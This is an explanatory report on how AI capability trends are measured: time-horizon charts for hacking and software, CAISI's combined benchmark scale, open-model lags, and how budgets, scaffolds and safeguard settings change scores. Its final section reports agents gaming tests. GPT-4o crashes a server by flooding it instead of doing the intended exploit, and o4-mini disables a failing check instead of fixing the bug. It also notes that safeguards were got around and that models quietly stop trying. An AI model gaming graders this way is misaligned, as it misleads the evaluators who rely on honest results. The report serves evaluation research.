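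METR (2026) also described even its expanded suite of 228 tasks as nearly saturated in a progress report, and it warns on its public chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Near the top of the range, a few tasks can change a result substantially. When METR removed the public tasks, about 15% of the total, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to a little over 7, almost entirely because the removed tasks included five machine-learning tasks on which the model did very well.

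The estimated horizon also depends on the choice of curve. *How to game the METR plot*, a critical post from December 2025, pointed out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had succeeded on almost 60% of tasks of one to two hours, yet had an estimated 50% horizon of 59 minutes. The model had solved no tasks of two to four hours, and those failures lowered the whole curve. When METR altered Opus 4.6's results so that the model succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, which was better than its real performance, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its occasional failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve and extended it towards longer tasks. Across the reasonable alternatives METR tried, the 50% horizon for this model varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by about 2. Those errors are large for a single model but small compared with a rise in horizons from seconds to hours.

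### Errors in the human times

Most of AISI's task lengths are experts' estimates, and it has only a few timed results for the six longest tasks. It acknowledges that the estimates could be too high or too low, and that other experts might have been faster or slower than the ones it timed.

METR has measured the size of such errors in its own suite. Where it had both an estimate and timed results, it calculated that 80% of estimates were within a factor of four of the task's true length. For single timed attempts, the factor was about three. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* reports an obvious error in METR's data, which listed the easy version of one task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

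Errors of this kind do not necessarily distort the doubling time. If every task's time were double its true value, every horizon would double and the trend would stay the same. The doubling time changes when the percentage error grows with the length of the task. Suppose the best horizon actually rose from 10 minutes to 80 in 15 months, which is three doublings at 5 months each. If the times for the short tasks were right but those for the long ones were double their true values, the chart would show a rise from 10 minutes to 160, which is four doublings at less than 4 months each.

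Long tasks are expensive to time, so their recorded lengths may be wrong. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports timed results for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR expects most of the longest times in its data to be overestimates, because the highest values in noisy data tend to be too high. A rough correction lowered Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 25% to 40%, though METR could not rule out no reduction at all or one as large as 60%. The correction hardly changed the horizons of models released before Opus 4.5. If AISI's times for long tasks are also too high, its trend is somewhat too steep for recent models.

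### Whether other data give the same trend

AISI fits its trend to few models, so one unusual model could in principle produce it. AISI tested this by leaving out each model in turn. The estimate from before Mythos Preview stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so no single model produces the trend. But every fit uses the same tasks and human times, so the check cannot detect a mistake in either.

METR's results are a better test because they come from different tasks and different human experts. AISI calculated from them that the 80% horizon for software tasks had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every 4 months with Mythos Preview included, which is close to AISI's own estimate of 4.7 months. But how closely they match depends somewhat on the period and the success rate. METR's January estimate of the doubling time for 50% horizons since the start of 2024 was 89 days, or 2.9 months.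 The mix of tasks also matters. When METR enlarged and revised its task suite, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, with largely the same models.

Peters (2025) applied the method to hacking as a personal project, using five sets of tasks that take an expert between half a second and 25 hours. Four sets were already public, and Peters wrote the fifth to cover very short tasks. The 50% horizon doubled about every 5 months and reached 6 minutes for the best models of mid-2025, a tenth of what METR had found for software. Peters listed serious weaknesses: each model had one attempt per task, an AI model helped to estimate most of the human times, and many of the tasks had almost certainly been in the models' training data. For the hardest tasks, the human time was that of the fastest team in a competition, which would make the horizons look short.

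Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, studied AI's offensive cyber capabilities with ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the 50% horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, has doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. Lyptus put the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex at about three hours.

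| Source | Tasks | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, February 2026 | Hacking | Since late 2024 | 4.7 months |
| METR, as AISI calculates it | Software | Since late 2024 | 4.2 months |
| METR, January 2026 | Software | Since 2024 | 2.9 months |
| Peters | Hacking | Since 2019 | 5 months |
| Lyptus Research | Hacking | Since 2024 | 5.7 months |
| Lyptus Research | Hacking | Since 2019 | 9.8 months |

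All of these support AISI's statement that horizons have been doubling in months rather than years, but they don't support giving the doubling time to a decimal place. Peters and Lyptus both went back to 2019 and got doubling times that differ by a factor of two. Their horizons are even harder to compare. If Peters's 6-minute horizon had doubled every 5 months, it would have reached about 24 minutes by early 2026, when Lyptus's two models came out, but Lyptus measured three hours. Faster progress may explain some of that gap, but the tasks, the human times and the test conditions also changed.

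### Whether human time measures difficulty for AI

All these studies assume that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI, but there are obvious exceptions. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) mentions simple spatial reasoning, which is quick for people but has been hard for AI models. AISI also acknowledges that human time is an inexact guide to difficulty.

In METR's suite, the time a task takes humans is, on average, a good guide to how often models succeed at it. Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of human time accounted for about 80% of the variation in success rates between tasks. But human time predicted success poorly when METR tried the method on video understanding. On visual computer use, such as clicking through a program's windows, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks. A horizon therefore applies only to the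 kind of work that was tested.

Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each of METR's tasks was for AI, based on which models had solved it, and compared that difficulty with the time humans needed. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with human time except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. A model that goes from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one has therefore improved much less than a model that goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold jumps on the chart. AISI's 16-minute estimate for Sonnet 4.5 falls within the 2-to-30-minute range. If hacking tasks behave like METR's software tasks, some of the growth AISI measured in 2025 may have been easier to achieve than it looks.

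In the same analysis, Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each model's estimated ability without converting it into human time. After rescaling, the points almost matched METR's published horizons, which supports METR's finding of an upward trend by showing that it is not simply a product of the human times. The use of human time as the unit is less secure, and so is any claim based on it that a model can now do a day's work.

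Critics have also asked whose time the charts use. In Transformer's *Against the METR graph* (January 2026), Nathan Witkin objected that METR relied on contrived tasks and a very small, biased sample of people. In METR's own data on a set of real repairs to its software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained it, and AI performance matched what the contractors' times would predict. A two-hour horizon is therefore closer to two hours of work by a capable newcomer, and someone who knows the system well might do the same work in 10 or 20 minutes. An attacker who has studied a company's network for weeks is more like the maintainer, so a model with a two-hour horizon would save that attacker less time than the number suggests.

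One criticism is that the tasks are contrived. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as limited resources or surroundings that change as one works. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy ones. This gives some reason to think the trend holds for real work, but no reason to think models can complete real tasks as long as those on the charts. The finding also concerns software work, and an intrusion into a defended network is messy in ways that METR did not design its list to capture.

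### Trend, forecast and threshold date

AISI's doubling time describes models it has already tested. AISI says the curve is neither a prediction nor a fixed law, and does not show when AI will reach any particular level. Forecasting from the trend requires assuming that growth will continue at the same rate. Predicting when AI will cross a threshold also requires choosing a task length that matters and justifying that choice.

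Kwa and colleagues took all of these steps for software and chose one month of human work, or 167 hours, partly because new employees start to be useful after about that long. Their central estimate for a 50% horizon of that length was mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. Using only models from 2024 and 2025 moved the date to around 2027. The interval accounts for chance in the choice of tasks and models but not for possible changes in the trend or for whether the results carry over to real work, which they said made up most of their uncertainty. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, extends METR's trend line as far as a 2,000-hour working year and labels the dates as extrapolations rather than forecasts of when AI will replace products.

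AISI has published no such date for hacking, and any estimate would be imprecise. For a threshold of a 40-hour working week, the time needed is the doubling time multiplied by log₂(40/current horizon in hours).

| 80% horizon today | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours (2.5 million tokens) | 35 months | 20 months |
| 14 hours (50 million tokens) | 12 months | 7 months |

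All four results use AISI's numbers, and they range from seven months to almost three years. They also assume a constant doubling time, which can greatly affect a forecast. According to Kwa's January note, changing a single setting for how doubling times change in one well-known forecasting model can move the predicted arrival of an automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

Peters defends horizon charts as an aid to planning, not a verdict on risk. A policymaker, Peters argues, can understand a six-minute task and start asking what defenders would need to do before models can manage a day-long one. The charts serve that purpose even if the doubling time is off by a month or two. They are much less useful for showing that models have crossed a threshold. The longest task in AISI's narrow suite is 12 hours, so the suite could not confirm a 40-hour horizon even if a model had one.

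## Charts that put many benchmarks on one scale

A time-horizon chart covers one kind of work and requires knowing how long each task takes a person. CAISI's trend charts put results from several fields on one scale, and they don't need human times because CAISI works out how hard each task is from which models solve it. In May 2026, CAISI used this scale to place DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind the American frontier.

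### Models as students, tasks as exam questions

The method is based on item response theory, a technique from educational testing that estimates test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together. If two groups of students sit different exams, their marks can't be compared directly, because one exam may be harder. But if some students sat both, an examiner can use their answers to put the two exams on one scale. CAISI treats models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. If enough models have taken both old and new tests, it can compare a 2024 model, tested on benchmarks that are now too easy, with a new one. The May chart combined 16 benchmarks and 35 models.

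Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is:

*p* = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

When ability equals difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. METR's success curve has the same S shape, with the logarithm of human time in place of δ. Estimating δ from results avoids relying on people's judgments of difficulty, which can be unreliable. On the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, for example, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for 22 language models, according to NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a summary of the guidance that separates benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy.

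CAISI's software estimates the values of θ and δ that best fit the whole table of results. It weights all fields equally, and all benchmarks equally within each field. Without this weighting, the 489 software problems in SWE-Bench Verified would far outweigh the 30 mathematics problems in OTIS-AIME-2025.

CAISI then converts θ to a scale like the Elo ratings used in chess. A model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a given task, where odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. One unit of θ is about 174 points. Only differences between scores are meaningful, because adding 100 points to every model's score and every task's difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged.

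Finally, CAISI fits a straight trend line through the frontier models released since OpenAI's o1, the first frontier model to support reasoning. It counts a model as frontier if its estimated ability is higher than that of every earlier model from the same country. The shaded band around the line shows which other straight lines would fit the data, but it doesn't account for the possibility that progress isn't linear.

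These details of the trend line come from a one-page appendix to CAISI's July assessment of GLM-5.2. In May, CAISI said it would soon publish a more in-depth account of the method, and the appendix is the fullest so far. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 later in July referred readers to earlier reports. NIST's February guidance covers a related family of statistical models and urges evaluators to disclose their assumptions, but it doesn't explain how CAISI builds these charts.

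### What a gap of 460 points means

In the May results, GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800. The ratio of their odds on any given task is:

10^((1260 − 800)/400) = 10^1.15 ≈ 14

The same ratio can mean a large or a small difference in success rate, depending on how hard the task is.

| GPT-5.5's chance of solving a task | DeepSeek V4 Pro's predicted chance |
|---|---|
| 99% | 88% |
| 90% | 39% |
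| 50% | 7% |
| 10% | 0.8% |

CAISI gives each score a margin of error of 28 points either way. If the two errors are independent, the gap is between about 420 and 500 points, which corresponds to odds of between about 11 to 1 and 18 to 1.

The raw scores look much closer. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, the hacking benchmark, GPT-5.5 scored 71% and DeepSeek 32%, so GPT-5.5's odds of success were about five times DeepSeek's. That is the widest raw gap in the table, except on one mathematics test where GPT-5.5 got everything right, which makes its odds infinite. It seems strange that the combined gap is nearly three times as wide as the gap on the hacking test.

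Part of the reason is that averaging over tasks of mixed difficulty shrinks odds ratios. For example, GPT-5.5 might solve 95% of the easy half of a test and 47% of the hard half. If DeepSeek's odds of success were 14 times lower on every task, it would solve 57% and 6%. The models' averages would be 71% and 32%, the same as their scores on the hacking test, and the odds would differ by a factor of only 5. When a task is very easy or very hard for both models, even a large difference in odds hardly changes the percentages.

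The ratios 14 to 1 and 5 to 1 can both be right, because the first describes the gap on a single task and the second describes the gap between two averages. Someone who reads "14 to 1" as describing test scores will expect a far bigger difference than CAISI measured.

The formula also predicts that, among tasks that only one of the two models solves, GPT-5.5 will solve 14 for every one that DeepSeek solves, whatever the tasks' difficulty. On SWE-Bench Verified, GPT-5.5 scored 81% and DeepSeek 74%. A 14-to-1 split would produce that 7-point gap only if GPT-5.5 alone solved about 7.5% of the tasks, DeepSeek alone solved about 0.5%, and the models agreed on the other 92%. That could happen if nearly all the tasks were either easy for both models or impossible for both. On the PUMaC 2024 mathematics problems, both scored 96%, so each must have solved about the same number of problems that the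 other missed. Those scores show no sign of a 14-to-1 advantage, but there were too few failures to tell much either way. Outsiders could check the prediction properly if they had the results for each task, but CAISI's tables give only averages.

Equal distances on the scale also don't correspond to equal amounts of anything practical. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on AI measurement, points out that modelling assumptions set the intervals on such scales, as they do with IQ. A model that gains 400 points has ten times the odds of succeeding at a given task, but it is not necessarily ten times as useful to a criminal.

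### What has to be true for one number to work

CAISI assumes that a single ability explains how a model does in every field. A fair amount of evidence supports something like this. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) argues that language models, unlike people, all start by learning to predict internet text, and that this shared training may dominate their scores. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found one large component in results across many benchmarks and a second, much smaller one that was barely distinguishable from noise.

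Epoch AI also found strong correlations between pairs of benchmarks, with medians of roughly 0.7 to 0.8 both within and across subject categories. Some of this correlation arises because newer models tend to be better at everything, so scores on two tests will correlate if the models tested span several years. The correlations are less useful for comparing two models released in the same month, one of which may be strong in mathematics and the other in hacking.

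Epoch's small second component is of this kind. Models that score high on it are good at agent tasks and bad at vision and mathematics. DeepSeek V4 Pro has nearly the opposite profile. It is 199 points below Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on CAISI's scale, which should put it behind on every test, yet it scored higher on all three mathematics tests. If there are several abilities, the combined score averages them, which makes DeepSeek look weaker at mathematics than it is and stronger at whatever it does worst.

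CAISI's formula also ranks tasks in the same order of difficulty for every model. It allows for a weaker model sometimes solving a task that a stronger one fails, but this should be uncommon when the gap between them is wide. *JE-IRT* (2025) examined 112 models on ten benchmarks, mostly question-and-answer tests, and found that nominally stronger models routinely missed questions that weaker ones answered correctly. If the same is true of CAISI's tasks, a model's score depends on which tasks it was given, and the published margins of error are too small.

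The equal weights are chosen, not estimated, so no data could show them to be wrong, but they give some benchmarks far more influence than others. Among the nine benchmarks in CAISI's main table, hacking has one (CTF-Archive-Diamond), abstract reasoning has one (ARC-AGI-2), and mathematics has three. Counting only those nine, CTF-Archive-Diamond and ARC-AGI-2 each get a fifth of the weight, and each mathematics benchmark gets a fifteenth.

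Mathematics probably counts for even less than that. In this method, a task helps to locate a model's ability in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the model's chance of solving it. This is 0.25 for a task the model solves half the time and about 0.04 for one it solves 96% of the time. The tests DeepSeek did best on, which every leading model nearly aces, therefore have little effect on the result, whatever their official weight.

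This supports a criticism by Brand and Lambert (2026) in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, a newsletter on open models. They attribute the large gap to three benchmarks: CTF-Archive-Diamond, ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench, CAISI's private software test. These are a third of the benchmarks in the nine-benchmark table but have half of the weight, and DeepSeek's scores on them are far enough from 100% to count fully. The result could still be right, since one would expect a real gap to appear on harder tests. But the eight-month figure depends largely on these three tests, and only CTF-Archive-Diamond, the hacking test, is public.

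CAISI used item response theory to estimate DeepSeek's 32% hacking score from a subset of the challenges. The method can use other models' results to correct for the subset being harder or easier than the full set, but not for DeepSeek being unusually good or bad at the kinds of challenge left out. If DeepSeek would have done better on those than its other results suggest, the 32% and its overall score are both too low. CAISI didn't give the size of the subset, and its July assessment still listed the 32% as imputed.

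PortBench doesn't fit the formula well for a different reason. The formula describes tasks that a model either solves or fails, but PortBench gives partial credit for the share of hidden tests that a translated program passes. So "odds of solving a task" has a looser meaning for PortBench.

### From points to months

CAISI turns a score into a lag by finding the earlier American model that had reached the same level. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, that model was GPT-5, released eight months earlier.

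Converting a gap in points to months depends on how fast the frontier was moving. American models went from about 800 points to 1260 in those eight months, an average of nearly 60 points a month. At that rate, CAISI's 28-point margin of error on DeepSeek's score equals only about two weeks. But progress was uneven. Opus 4.6 stood at 999 in February, so the frontier gained some 200 points in the first six months and 260 in the next two or three. When progress is slower, the same error in the score changes the estimate in months by more.

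For the same reason, a gap can widen in points while it stays the same in months. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* contrasts CAISI's widening gap with a fairly steady one on an index from Artificial Analysis, an independent tester. The article also suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda. Yet CAISI itself described the American lead as steady over time, at roughly eight months. Readers can reach different conclusions from CAISI's chart depending on whether they look at the vertical distance between the two lines, which shows the gap in points, or the horizontal distance, which shows it in months.

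The more serious challenge is that a similar method gives a different number of months. Epoch AI also uses item response theory to combine benchmarks into an index, and found that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January 2026. According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI estimates a difficulty for each benchmark, while CAISI estimates one for each task. The two also use different benchmarks, which may matter more. Brand and Lambert, reading Epoch AI's index over a longer period, put the gap at three to seven months. They also object that both organizations run models in simple standard setups instead of the coding tools that developers train them to use. Brand thinks open models are closer to the frontier than Lambert does.

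Much of the difference may come from whether the tests were public or private. *How far behind are open models?* compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by 8 to 10 months on private ones and 4 to 6 months on public ones. Epoch's four-month estimate falls in the public range and CAISI's eight-month estimate in the private one, and CAISI found large gaps on both of its held-out tests. This pattern would appear if developers tuned their models to public tests. But weaknesses in the comparison could inflate the private figure. For example, testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep private questions secret, and faulty hosting can lower the scores. That worry applies less to CAISI, which ran DeepSeek on its own cloud servers and reproduced one of the developer's published results.

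In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that each benchmark is useful only for one era, because developers design it to separate the models of the day and then train models until it no longer does. They therefore split the history into three eras, each with its own tests. They found that the time open models took to match an era's first leading closed model roughly halved from each era to the next, reaching 4.8 months in the latest. A single trend line would hide this cycle of catching up. But they chose the eras and tests by judgment, and three eras are very few to draw a trend from.

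Hacking is the field where the lag matters most to defenders, and both governments have measured it there. In its July 2026 comparison, AISI matched models' average success rates on its 70 narrow tasks, and the number of steps they completed in simulated networks, with those of earlier closed models. It did not use a common scale. The table shows AISI's results beside CAISI's.

| Open-weight model | Tester | Tests | Closest match | Lag |
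|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Five fields combined | GPT-5 | 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | Narrow cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | Simulated network | Below Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Four fields combined | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Hacking | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Narrow cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
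| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Simulated networks | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

A lag depends on both the model and the tasks used to measure it. GLM-5.2 is four months behind the frontier on short exercises and nearly seven on long attacks. AISI's headline range of four to seven months is the range for GLM-5.2. DeepSeek's lag in the simulated network must be longer than seven months, because Sonnet 4.5 was itself behind the frontier.

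CAISI's two overall figures aren't directly comparable either, because the tests changed. Its July assessment lists no test of abstract reasoning, one of DeepSeek's weakest fields in May, and adds the hacking test ExploitBench. Chinese developers' apparent progress, from eight months behind in April to six in June, may come partly from this change. The six-month figure does have outside support, because Cloutier and colleagues, using different benchmarks, also found that GLM-5.2 had passed GPT-5.2 after six months.

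The result also depends on which earlier models are available for comparison. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) placed DeepSeek V4 Pro between GPT-5 (August 2025) and Opus 4.5 (November 2025) on AISI's narrow tasks. AISI rounded up to Opus 4.5, which gives a lag of five months, while rounding down to GPT-5 gives eight, the same as CAISI's overall figure. Leading models come out every few weeks or months, so the method is not precise enough to give a lag to the nearest month.

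AISI presents the lag as time for defenders to prepare using the best closed models before anyone can download an equally capable one. Defenders therefore need to know how long today's best closed models will stay ahead, but every figure in the table measures how long an open model took to match an earlier closed one. Those past lags predict the future one only if the gap stays constant. In July, AISI warned that its results couldn't predict whether open models would repeat the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated the cyber lag at six to seven months. AISI has since judged that the gap has broadly held, after Kimi K3.1 Pro performed as well in new simulated networks as an Anthropic model four months older. A defender who had planned in July around the shortest estimate would have been about right by that last test, and ready earlier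 than necessary by Epoch's estimate.

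## How budgets, tools and test conditions change the score

Saying that one model is four months behind another assumes that both had an equal chance to show what they could do. Testers use the term "elicitation" for the effort to get a model's best performance. It includes choosing the scaffold, token budget, number of attempts and safeguard settings. Each choice can change the same model's score, so a score reflects both the model and the test conditions. Judging risk from a score requires knowing whether each condition raised or lowered it and whether a real attacker would face the same limits.

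### Token budgets

In March 2026, AISI and Irregular reported what happened when they raised the limits on some of their private hacking tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt instead of its usual 2.5 million, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, success rose roughly with the logarithm of the tokens used:

success rate ≈ *a* + *b* × log₂(tokens)

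Each doubling of the budget therefore adds about the same number of percentage points, *b*. AISI gives the example of a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is a 25-fold increase, or 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 points. At that rate, another 25 points would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens. The pattern can't continue indefinitely, since no model can score above 100%. AISI also had too few runs to estimate exact success rates.

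Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. These long runs cost about $10 on average, and all cost less than $60. A criminal who hopes to make thousands from a break-in would be unlikely to stop at the usual cap of 2.5 million tokens to save a few dollars, so the cap lowers the score by imposing a limit that most attackers wouldn't face.

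Attackers have some reason to stop early. Irregular proposes measuring cost per success, the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. As the token budget grows, this cost falls at first, then rises when the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that have already gone wrong. An attacker with many possible targets might stop near the budget where cost per success is lowest and try elsewhere, while one who wants a particular target might keep spending.

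Older models gained less from large budgets. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), which describes an international testing exercise, reports that a much larger budget gave one model only negligible gains on Cybench, a public set of hacking tasks. AISI estimates that models began to gain more in about November 2025. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that performance levels off past a certain number of tokens in every release period it examined. For hacking, that point may lie beyond the budgets AISI has tried, because all ten models it tested on narrow tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens.

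That result comes from *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), an AISI-led study that also tested six models in other fields. The table shows the average gain from exceeding the budget evaluators usually allow.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
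| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The small gains on the two software tests partly reflect budgets that were already large. AISI put the gain on those tests at about 25% when the budget rose tenfold from 1 million tokens. By contrast, HealthBench's usual budget is tiny, but a budget hundreds of times larger made almost no difference. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program or trying out an exploit. If so, a low-budget test will underestimate hacking ability more than the ability to give advice that nobody can check on the spot.

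### Fair comparison or highest performance

The 2.5-million-token cap that AISI keeps to make results comparable holds some models back more than others. AISI found that the fewest tokens any agent needed for a task rose roughly in proportion to the time a human expert would take. The cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which often only the newest models could finish. Raising the budget to 50 million tokens lengthened one recent model's time horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

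Comparing models requires giving them all the same budget, but finding the most each can do requires adding tokens until its score stops rising, which happens at different points for different models. No single budget works well for both purposes. McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing scores across a wide range of budgets, with the same range for every model. Scores at the upper end give some idea of what a well-funded attacker could achieve, and those at the lower end show what someone could do cheaply. They also warn that even a shared set-up may not bring out everything a model can do. AISI says it now tests frontier models at several budgets and is working out how to tell when a budget is large enough to be informative.

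Different governments' token budgets are hard to compare because the totals depend on how repeated input is counted. An agent usually re-reads much of its earlier work at every step, so it can process many times more tokens than there are in the new text. In its GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI allowed 1 million "weighted" tokens per hacking challenge on CTF-Archive-Diamond. It counts all output, plus 23% of unique input and 2% of total input, including anything the model reads again. If an agent writes 300,000 tokens and reads 10 million, of which 500,000 are unique, CAISI's count is 300,000 + 115,000 + 200,000, or 615,000, which is within its limit. Counting every processed token equally gives 10.3 million, about four times AISI's usual cap.

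### Scaffolds, prompts and model versions

A larger budget only helps if the scaffold lets the model use it. Models can process only a limited amount of text at once, so for its long runs AISI added a tool that replaces older material with a summary. AISI couldn't say exactly how much of the improvement came from the scaffold rather than the model.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) compared a simple scaffold, in which a model alternates between reasoning and using tools, with the best scaffolds that outside developers had built for SWE-bench, a software-repair test. In late 2024, the better scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40%. The gap had narrowed by the December 2025 Trends Report, but AISI couldn't tell whether scaffolds had come to matter less or the test had become too easy to show a difference.

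Basic scaffolds generally lower scores, and attackers don't have to use them. They can download a better one or build their own, though this takes skill and time. Small faults in a scaffold can also lower scores. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which errors in using tools accounted for more than half of failed tasks, and work in which adding a missing tool often improved performance by more than 10%.

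The wording of a prompt can also affect the score. For its mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai, GLM-5.2's developer, that told the model how to lay out its answer. Without that prompt, scores were 5–10% lower. CAISI also says its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its system prompt, scaffold and token budget.

Because of these details, some critics say that government testers get too little out of open-weight models. Brand and Lambert, for example, object to simple standard set-ups. AISI has conceded that it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. CAISI took more care with GLM-5.2, using the developer's recommended settings and reproducing two of the developer's published scores. This makes a serious set-up error unlikely, but it doesn't show that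 the model performed as well as it could on long hacking tasks.

The complaint is stronger about the scores themselves than about the gap between open and closed models, because a standard scaffold can hold back closed models too. GPT-5.5 fully exploited none of the V8 flaws in the main test, but it fully exploited one when run in OpenAI's own command-line tool. Still, attackers can keep improving their use of an open-weight model indefinitely, including by fine-tuning it on hacking tasks, because the developer can't take it back. A score from the week of release may therefore become less accurate over time, even though the released file never changes.

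A closed model can change without getting a new name. After the AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first results for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, it received a newer checkpoint, a version from later in the model's training. The newer checkpoint did better on hacking and was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated networks, one of which no model had solved before. The Trends Report plots models by their original release date, although AISI tested later checkpoints of some models from before 2025. AISI says this may have made progress look slower than it was, because the chart shows later performance at earlier dates.

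### The number of attempts

AISI's average success rate measures how often a model succeeds, but an attacker may need to succeed only once. If a model has a 20% chance on each attempt and the attempts are independent, it has an 89% chance of at least one success in ten (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The real chance is usually lower, because models tend to solve a task nearly every time or never, and further attempts don't help with the tasks they never solve.

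Testers can also let a model submit several answers in one attempt. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 999 answers and counted the attempt as a success if any was right. The gain over counting only the first answer ranged from 6 points on FrontierMath to 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was correct and 9 when it wasn't.

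Whether it is realistic to tell a model when it has succeeded depends on the task. An attacker can often see at once whether an exploit has worked, so AISI had good reason to give models this feedback in its hacking tests. Someone who asks for expert advice may be unable to tell which of several answers is right. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. Unlimited attempts can also make hacking tests too easy, because a failed attack on a well-guarded company may alert its defenders.

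### Testing with safeguards off

Developers protect closed models mainly by training them to refuse dangerous requests and by adding separate filters, called classifiers, that detect and block misuse. In its July assessment, CAISI measured the abilities of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with these filters off but the models' refusal training still in place.

An automatic test counts a blocked request as a failure, so a low score with the filters on could mean either that the model lacked the skill or that the filter blocked the requests. A filter can fail or be switched off, but that won't give the model a skill it lacks. By December 2025, AISI had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested.

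AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that AISI switches off developers' classifiers in these tests to measure the most a model can do, and that these conditions do not reflect how developers release their models. An ordinary criminal using the public version has to get past the classifiers, which takes time and may get the account closed. For that person, the score is closer to an upper limit on what the tested set-up could provide than to a prediction. It is more relevant to an attacker who has stolen the model or found a reliable jailbreak.

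Open-weight models have no such outer filters unless the person running them adds some. People can also undo a downloaded model's training to refuse, but CAISI didn't test any model altered in this way. Its tests may therefore underestimate what an attacker could get from an open-weight model that refuses often. This was probably a small problem for GLM-5.2, which never refused in ten trials of exploit development. A capability chart that places GLM-5.2 below GPT-5.5 compares their skills, but it doesn't show which would be more useful to a criminal, who would face filters only on GPT-5.5.

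Refusals can lower scores even when the filters are off, because the model itself may still decline a task or quietly stop trying. AISI staff reviewed 6,390 records of agents' work for *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* and found refusals and faulty tool use. Readers can't distinguish either problem from a lack of ability by looking at the score alone.

### Passing without the intended skill

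The conditions described so far mostly make models look weaker than they are, but agents can also pass a test without using the skill it is meant to measure. Hamin and Edelman describe two kinds of such cheating in CAISI's tests. In solution contamination, the agent finds information that gives away the answer. In grader gaming, the agent satisfies the automatic grader without doing the intended task.

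CAISI found the highest rate of cheating on its internal version of CVE-Bench, where agents must exploit a known software flaw. At least 4.8% of the logs contained a successful solution that relied on cheating, compared with 0.3% or less for each kind of cheating it found on Cybench and SWE-bench Verified. In one CVE-Bench task, an agent was supposed to send a request that would put a server into an endless loop. GPT-4o instead sent the server endless random data until it stopped responding, and the grader counted this as a success because it checked only whether the server was down. In a software-repair task, OpenAI's o4-mini was asked to fix a bug that made an internal check fail, but it disabled the check instead.

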